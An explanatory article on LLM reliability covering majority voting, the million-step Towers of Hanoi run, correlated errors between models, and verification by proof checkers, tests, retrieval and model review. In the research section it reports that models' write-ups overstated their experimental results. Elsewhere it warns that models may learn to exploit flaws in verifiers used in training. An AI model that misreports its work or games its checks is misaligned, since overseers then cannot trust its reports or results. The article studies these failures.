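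Voting would have both effects on the car-wash question, which has only two possible answers. If GPT-5's true success rate were 70% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40%, as in Wunderlich's ten-run test, a majority vote over five runs would raise GPT-5's to 84% and lower Gemini's to 32%. Voting would probably not help the 33 models that never answered "drive".

### How much does voting gain?

Researchers call voting over several answers from one model "self-consistency". The usual gain is 5 to 17 percentage points on questions that a model answers in a single response, according to *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026).

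Voting can make a correct answer less likely on harder questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers with majority votes over 64 answers for small models on hard science problems, and voting lowered the chance of success on most of the problems. Overall accuracy did not necessarily fall, because a problem with a 10% success rate can lose at most 10 points, while one with a 60% success rate can gain up to 40. The paper also looked for a way to tell from a few samples which problems to vote on, but neither of the two obvious signals, agreement between the samples and the model's uncertainty about each token, worked.

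*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added, because benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer when it misses a question. Its accuracy is 60% with one run, 63% with a vote of five, and 51% with a vote of 101. Most of the gain on easy questions comes from the first few votes, while accuracy on hard questions keeps falling as more are added.

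Voting may help less when models reason before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes errors rarer but concentrates the remaining ones on the same wrong answer. Going from one sample to eight appeared to help three times as much without reasoning as with it. By the paper's own account, the evidence that this concentration itself weakens voting is only suggestive. In 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, no scheme that gave confident answers more weight clearly beat a plain majority vote.

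On some tasks, repeated runs rarely disagree, so voting can change little. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes an experiment in which models predicted how individual people would vote. Claude made the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84 to 90%. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the error rate for the worst-represented group.

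### A million steps without an error

Voting has had its most impressive success on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which researchers split into very small steps. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves. In tests at Apple, leading reasoning models of the time failed completely beyond about eight disks, according to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025).

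Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, attempted the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They called the model separately for each move. The prompt contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it alone. The model replied with a move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passed to the next call. Because no call included the earlier history, the model couldn't imitate its own mistakes as the models in Sinha and colleagues' experiments did.

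For every move, the scaffold collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asked for another. The researchers chose not to repair malformed answers because they had noticed that bad formatting often accompanied confused reasoning.

The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers. In preliminary tests, the model got 0.22% of steps wrong. At that rate, a single run would have an even chance of making an error within the first 315 moves, and would make about 2,300 errors over the whole puzzle. With voting, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using more than three million calls to the model.

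The table gives estimates from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for several models. The team made these estimates before it began discarding suspicious answers. The lead is how many votes ahead an answer must be for a 95% chance of a run without errors.

| Model | Error rate per step | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
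| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |

In theory, the cheapest option was gpt-oss-20B, an open model with an error rate 16 times that of GPT-4.1 mini. The team chose GPT-4.1 mini because the service that ran it was more reliable. Llama 3.2 3B got every step wrong, so more votes would not have helped.

#### Why a lead of three was enough

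Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$ and otherwise goes to a single wrong answer. Voting stops when one answer leads by $k$. Any sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right answer contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones. If we change every right vote in it to a wrong one and vice versa, we get a sequence that ends in a win for the wrong answer. The first sequence is more probable than the second by a factor of

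$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k,$$

and this factor is the same for every such pair. The right answer is therefore that many times more likely to win. Since one of the two must eventually win, the chance that the step is right is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

The chance that all $s$ steps are right is the chance that voting gets one step right, raised to the power $s$. If $p$ is 0.99, a lead of three gives about a one-in-three chance of completing a million steps without an error, and a lead of four gives about 99%. For GPT-4.1 mini, whose $p$ was 0.9978, a lead of two would give less than 1% and a lead of three about 99%.

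Longer tasks need only slightly more votes, because each one-vote increase in the required lead divides the error rate by the same factor. At $p = 0.99$ that factor is 99, so a lead of six would be enough for a 95% chance of completing a billion steps. By the same formula, voting makes a correct answer less likely when $p$ is below one half and there is only one rival answer. If $p$ is 0.4, the chance of getting the step right falls to 23% with a lead of three and 16% with a lead of four.

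The small steps matter as much as the voting. If each call produced a long series of moves, two answers would count as agreeing only if every move matched, and few answers would be entirely right. Meyerson and colleagues' formulas imply that at $p = 0.99$, asking for 1,000 moves per call would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one.

#### Steps that were harder than the rest

The formula assumes that errors are random and that every step has the same $p$. In a test of these assumptions, GPT-4.1 mini made about 22 errors in each of two runs through the same 10,000 steps, and it never failed on the same step twice. Most of its errors were therefore random, but a sample of 10,000 steps could easily miss a few on which the model usually fails.

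The full run contained some steps of this kind. When the researchers repaired malformed answers and allowed very long ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than chance would produce. Discarding suspicious answers removed many of these shared errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The smallest disk had just moved, and the right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In the wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. But these answers didn't all give the same resulting position, and the scaffold counted each different position as a separate answer. This split the votes for the wrong move, which probably helped the right move win.

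A single bad step could have ruined the whole run. If $p$ had been 0.4 on one of the million steps, with all other votes going to the same wrong move, voting until one move led by three would have picked the wrong move 77% of the time. Requiring a larger lead would have made that error more likely.

### Does it work on less tidy tasks?

The experiment tested only whether a model can follow instructions reliably. The researchers gave the model both the steps and the strategy for a puzzle that a short ordinary program can solve. They chose this puzzle to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. Cognizant says the next step is to apply the method to planning and generating ideas.

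Other features of the puzzle made voting easy. Each prompt contained everything the model needed. The scaffold could check whether two answers matched by comparing them exactly. The moves existed only as text, so collecting several wrong ones did no irreversible damage.

In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues had the model find the steps as well. They used separate calls to propose ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, vote on the proposals, and solve the pieces. With enough votes, the system multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly every time and two six-digit numbers about 95% of the time. This extends the method, but multiplication still has exact answers and divides neatly into parts.

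Exact comparison becomes a problem when agents use websites. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested voting on each action an agent took. Success on the benchmark Online-Mind2Web fell from 22.6% with one proposed action per step to 15.1% with 20. The paper suggests that the vote splits when proposals word the same action differently. If seven proposals describe the right action in seven different ways, a wrong action proposed twice in the same words can win.

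Instead of taking a vote, a system can have a second model choose between the proposals. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long tasks in a computer terminal. Accuracy improved by 5 to 10%, and repeated attempts gave more consistent results. The agents also followed instructions better and did more testing and debugging. Unlike voting, this method works only if the second model can recognise the better action.

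An agent can also finish the whole task several times and vote on its final answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* simulated this with repeated runs of four models on 200 multi-step questions. Voting across three runs gained only 0 to 2 points. According to the paper, this is because an early wrong action tends to commit the agent to a wrong path, and the agent often takes the same wrong action on each run.

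The repeated runs were more useful as a warning that an answer might be wrong. When the system answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models. However, it left 38 to 46% of the questions unanswered, which would have to be handled another way, and it would still let through any mistake that appeared in all three runs.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

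Voting across different models might catch the failures that one model repeats. It wouldn't have helped with the car wash question, though, because 42 of the 53 models in Wunderlich's first round answered "walk".

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On HELM, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer in 60% of these cases, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

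Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more, but so did accurate models with no obvious connection. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will both be marked wrong, and this will happen most often to accurate models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. This correction is necessary because two good models agree on many questions simply by being right. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, their similarity is

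$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time if they were independent. If they agreed 90% of the time instead, $\kappa$ would be 0.46. The researchers calculated agreement from the probabilities that models gave to each option, so a near-tie doesn't count as a complete disagreement.

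They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups, and this trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, but later work with newer models also finds many shared errors.

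#### How many independent votes is a committee worth?

The average of $k$ votes is less reliable when their errors are correlated. If the average correlation between two members' errors is $\phi$, the result varies as much as the average of

$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

independent votes. With $\phi$ at zero, nine members are worth nine votes, and with $\phi$ at one, they are worth one. For any value in between, $n$ can never exceed $1/\phi$, however many members join.

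*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted a label as correct if it matched the most common choice among 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that above 2.6.

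The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time. Changing the prompts and temperatures made little difference, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since a third of the pairs were among those that people disagreed about most.

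Other panels have given similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten open-weight models judging other models' responses were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

A majority vote can still be more accurate than most of the models voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers conclude that voting doesn't help, but the vote made more than a third fewer errors than the average model. It was less accurate than Gemini partly because the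 weakest models, with accuracies below 60%, had the same voting weight as the others.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options per question, one model will often be right by luck. The figure therefore doesn't establish Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models collectively "know" nearly all the answers. Some of the hardest questions also referred to documents that the models hadn't received, so voting couldn't recover the missing information.

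In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt checked labels for products in online shops. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed each of its members. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between members from the same model family and 0.34 between members from different families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt. A committee is therefore a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best at a task, though the best model may do better alone, as in the test on Colombian law.

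## Can checking remove the errors?

Majority voting selects the answer a model gives most often, so it can miss a rare correct answer that a verifier could identify. If a model solves a problem once in 100 runs, voting will almost certainly fail, but a scaffold that reruns the model until a program confirms the answer has a 95% chance of finding it within 300 runs.

In 2024 this looked like a cheap way to get strong results from weak models. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Five attempts per problem solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per problem with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved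 26.7% for $51.

Much of this depended on having a program to check the answers. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B gave at least one right answer to 82.9% of the questions in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. Some of the 98.4% may have been lucky guesses, since even the tiny model Pythia-160M eventually got 57% of such problems right. When the scaffold had to choose an answer by voting, or with a model trained to score answers, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Repetition also helps only when the model has some chance of solving the problem. None of the Pythia models solved a single problem from a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

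### The false-positive limit

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, pointed out that this method has a ceiling whenever the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose one run is right with probability $a$, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. A run then produces an accepted right answer with probability $a$ and an accepted wrong one with probability $(1-a)f$. Otherwise the verifier rejects the answer, and the scaffold starts again with the same probabilities. Rejections delay the outcome without changing the balance between the other two possibilities, so the first accepted answer is right with probability

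$$\frac{a}{a + (1-a)f}.$$

If $a$ is 0.2 and $f$ is 0.1, 71% of the answers the scaffold returns are right, however many runs it makes. More runs only make the verifier more likely to accept something. With one run, the scaffold returns a right answer 20% of the time, a wrong one 8% of the time, and otherwise nothing. With up to ten runs, it returns a right answer 68.8% of the time and a wrong one 27.5% of the time.

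The same result is simpler in terms of odds. A verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $1/f$, but only once. Here it raises them from 1:4 to 10:4. This model would need a verifier that passes no more than about one wrong answer in 400 for accepted answers to be right 99% of the time. A better model can reach 99% with a weaker verifier. If the model is right 90% of the time, the verifier can pass one wrong answer in 11.

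Checking removes fewer errors when a model fails the same tasks every time. On a task that the model never solves, every accepted answer is wrong, and with enough attempts an imperfect verifier will often accept one. Suppose $a$ is 0.5 for half of the tasks and zero for the rest, with $f$ still at 0.1. After one run of each task, 77% of the accepted answers are right. If the scaffold retries each task until the verifier accepts an answer, only 45% are right.

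Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. For example, one task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted decimals into whole numbers and still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

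The researchers then added a penalty for wrong programs. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test, even if making attempts carried no penalty. With that penalty, the scaffold in the example above should not submit anything, because 80% of its accepted answers would have to be right for it to break even.

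Most of the false positives came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, and the models are now old. Neither fact affects the formula, but developers can improve both $a$ and $f$. The experiment also gives reason to be cautious about the 56% on SWE-bench Lite, because Brown and colleagues used the same tests to choose a program and to grade it. Any wrong program that passed would have counted as a success.

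### From proof checkers to self-review

The table lists common verifiers, roughly from strongest to weakest. The order isn't strict, since a capable model may catch bugs that a thin test suite misses.

| Verifier | What it checks | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every logical step towards a formal statement | Whether the statement means what people think it means | Writing the proof in a formal language |
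| Test suite | A program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Inputs that nobody chose | Writing good tests |
| Retrieved source | Whether a source exists and supports a claim | Errors in the source itself | A search and careful reading |
| Another model | Almost anything, including style and reasoning | Errors that both models make, and rules the reviewer doesn't know | Further model runs |
| The model itself | Almost anything | Many of its own repeatable failures | A longer answer or another run |

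### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on how many failed attempts came first or whether anyone understands the argument. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help in November 2026, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read that much, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit behind Lean had run the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof by the next day.

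According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. They covered 372 mathematical problems, and about 45% came with Lean code, which lets a computer check a proof. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

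Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some to repair proofs or correct claims. These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody had examined all the unchecked papers as closely. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) adds that his concern is with the proofs not verified in Lean, which make up more than half of the total.

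#### Is it the right statement?

A proof covers only the statement that someone formalised. Xena illustrates this with a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. For all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$, it states that

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof. For example, any statement about all whole numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is true, because there are no such numbers.

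An expert can spot the zero in two lines of code, but some statements rest on far more code. Lean's main library lacks many of the definitions needed to state the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification, and about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the proved theorem means. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof went through, presumably because a mistake in the catalogue would probably have made the theorem false.

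OpenAI had Lean code for 290 theorems, but for around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than that, though a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

People can also disagree about whether a correctly proved theorem is the one that matters. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and said they were satisfied, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page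 written proof. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the code establishes only "weak existence", which doesn't meet the official description of the prize problem unless further properties are also proved. Lean can't settle this dispute, because both sides can accept every line of the proof.

#### Is it the same proof?

Correct Lean code also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right, though readers may take it as evidence. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x+1)(x-1)^2$. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the right factors.

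They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. For instance, one estimate in the paper relies on four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem stands, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper still has to check that lemma.

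Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result applies to methods that would work on every possible text, so people can still check a particular paper against its code.

#### Can the checker itself fail?

Lean's kernel has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which predicts that a simple rule for halving and tripling whole numbers always leads to 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that exists to catch such mistakes. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, the two checkers had different bugs, and the expression that Lean's kernel failed to inspect happened to be one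 that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

In James Reason's safety model, this is a failure in which the flaws in two layers of defense line up. Independent errors would very rarely line up by chance, but a model that searches for anything a checker will accept can find cases where they do. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its author had copied that part of the design. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example, and a fix for nanoda was already available. Running current versions of two separately written checkers therefore remains a very strong test.

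#### What does it cost?

Formal proofs used to be so laborious that mathematicians expected a full Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. An Anthropic model finished one in 11 days, with several dozen agents writing 6 billion tokens, according to SiliconANGLE. Xena describes running out of memory while trying to compile the 13-million-line result and needing to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find a solution for Navier-Stokes and 17 more, about a fifth as long, to formalise and verify it.

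### Turning software tests into proofs

Proof checkers can replace some software tests too. Developers often use fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can find crashes but can't rule them out, because there are too many possible inputs to try. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how Claude turned such tests into proofs for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

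According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers 239 test programs built from the libraries, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs finish without crashing, misusing memory or violating the checks written into them. That is valuable for security because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it doesn't mean the libraries give the right results.

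Proving that software gives the right results requires a full specification of what it should do. Google DeepMind wrote one for the encryption code in the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that DeepMind's agents then produced 5.3 million lines of Lean to show that the compiled program's instructions behave as specified. The agents flagged 1% of the code for people to review. Encryption suits this approach because its rules are already mathematical. Most applications have no such rules, and there is no formal definition of a good holiday booking, for example. Metz also points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using the software.

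Developers can also use these verifiers during training. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewards open models for programs that pass a formal check in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A low false-positive rate matters even more in training than in ordinary use. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model may learn to exploit flaws in the verifier used to train it, and it would then keep doing so in later tasks.

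### Looking up a source

For questions about case law or medicine, where formal proof doesn't help, a scaffold can search for documents and give them to the model with the question. This method, called retrieval, addresses failures that come from missing facts, such as the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' work, and lets a user check an answer against its source.

Legal research is a demanding test because a lawyer needs both a real case and an accurate account of it. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 questions to commercial LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools that search legal databases before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Retrieval helped, but a link to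 a real case didn't guarantee that the case supported the claim. The tools have since changed, so these rates are not a guide to current products.

A source can also be real and relevant but wrong. The AI Incident Database describes a test in which Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. A program that checked only whether each paper existed would have passed all of them. A second check against a list of retractions would have caught them with almost no extra work.

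### Asking another model

A second model can review things that no program can score, but its reviews are less dependable. Anthropic tested models as code reviewers on 21 logic bugs that developers had already found and fixed in widely used software. In a logic bug, a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. A model read the faulty code and proposed inputs that might trigger the bug. A program then ran the faulty and repaired versions on those inputs and counted a success only if their outputs differed.

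Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs in three runs each, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). When the researchers told it which rule the program was meant to obey, it found 20, so its main difficulty was working out the rule rather than finding the violation. Someone who asks a model to review code will get a better review if they write down what the code has to guarantee, which is also the first step towards a formal proof.

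If such a reviewer passed 10 of every 21 wrong programs, $f$ would be about 0.48, and the accuracy of the model that is right 20% of the time would rise only to about 34%. This estimate is pessimistic for everyday work, since these bugs had already got past human developers. Reviewers are also improving quickly. Without being told the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that gain may come from memory, because newer models could recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five.

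Finding a bug takes skill, but in this test confirming a proposed one only requires running the program twice, so the reviewer's false alarms do little harm. If the model only wrote "this code looks wrong", a person would have to investigate each complaint. However, when the reviewer finds no bug, the test doesn't confirm that the code is sound. Models that share errors, as those in Kim and colleagues' study did, are especially likely to approve each other's mistakes.

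### Asking the same model again

The simplest check is to ask a model to review its own answer. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tried this on school arithmetic problems and gave the model no outside information about whether its answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89% after two.

A model this accurate gives 21 right answers for every wrong one. Review helps only if it is more than 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. That is hard if the error came from the model's parameters, since the same parameters produce the review. Asking the model to look for mistakes may also imply that there is one. On a harder task, where most of the first answers are wrong, the same reviewer could fix more answers than it spoils.

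Newer reasoning models correct some of their own mistakes before answering, and agents can learn from failed tests and error messages. Neither helps much when a model lacks a fact it needs and has nowhere to look it up.

One of the best-known mistakes of this kind happened in a New York court in 2023. A lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* used ChatGPT to find precedents, and several of the cases it produced did not exist. When he asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, the answer was yes. He and a colleague submitted the cases, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. A search in any legal database would have exposed the fake cases within minutes.

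Such filings have become common. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with invented citations or similar AI errors, which had passed 500 cases by November 2025. Many involved people representing themselves. The list can't give an error rate, because it includes only errors that somebody caught and a court mentioned, and it doesn't count all the filings written with AI. But it does show that an easy and nearly perfect check for invented cases removes no errors when people don't run it. A scaffold could run that check automatically on every citation, leaving lawyers to judge whether each real case supports the argument.

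### Research that no program can mark

Open-ended research combines work that is easy to check with conclusions that aren't. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one designed by humans, which the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

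Epoch AI could tell because it had a measurable target and a human result to compare with. A reader with only the write-up would have been in the same position as the graders in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment, who found wrong recommendations persuasive. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers' judgement could also be wrong. Still, it is plausible that agents are better at engineering than at drawing conclusions, because an agent learns at once when its code doesn't run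 but gets no error message when an experiment fails to support the conclusion it draws.

Ordinary tools could close part of this gap. A scaffold can rerun an experiment from scratch, compare each number in the write-up with the logs, and reject the report if any differ. That would catch an inflated score, but not an experiment that looks fair and tests the wrong thing. Catching that requires a statement of what the research was meant to establish, and for a new question, working that out is often a large part of the research.

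## How much does the scaffold change?

Voting and checking are only two of the jobs a scaffold can do. Even an agent that uses neither needs software to give it the task, run the commands it writes, and end the run.

### What a scaffold does during one task

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The scaffold first assembles the context, which is everything the model will read: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the programmer's request. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, gives the model only a command line. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add special tools for searching and editing files, along with much longer instructions.

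The model replies with text that requests an action, such as running the test. The scaffold finds the request in the reply, checks that the action is allowed, carries it out, and adds the result to the context. Then it calls the model again. This loop continues as the model reads files, edits one, and reruns the test.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold normally sends the whole history each time. If the instructions and tool descriptions take up $s$ tokens and each step adds $d$ more, the model reads a total of

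$$ns + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,d$$

tokens over $n$ steps. With $s$ at 10,000 and $d$ at 1,000, that is 390,000 tokens for 20 steps and 1.18 million for 40. A long history can also exceed what the model is able to read at once. Many scaffolds therefore cut old outputs or replace them with a summary, and some store notes in files for later steps.

The run ends when the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on time or steps. Some scaffolds check the work first, for instance by running tests or using a second model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) sorts the scaffold's jobs into six groups: observation, context, control, action, stored state, and verification.

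### The same model in different scaffolds

To measure what a scaffold contributes, researchers keep the model and tasks fixed and change the scaffold. But scores also vary between runs of the same agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that across ten runs on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench, an unchanged agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6 points, depending on the agent. In a small test on τ-bench, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold altered GPT-4o's score by up to four tasks out of 15, while noise between single runs was about two tasks.

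*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared swapping the scaffold with rerunning the same agent, using seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. The set of tasks that only one scaffold solved changed on the next run. Averaged over the seven models, no scaffold was clearly better than another.

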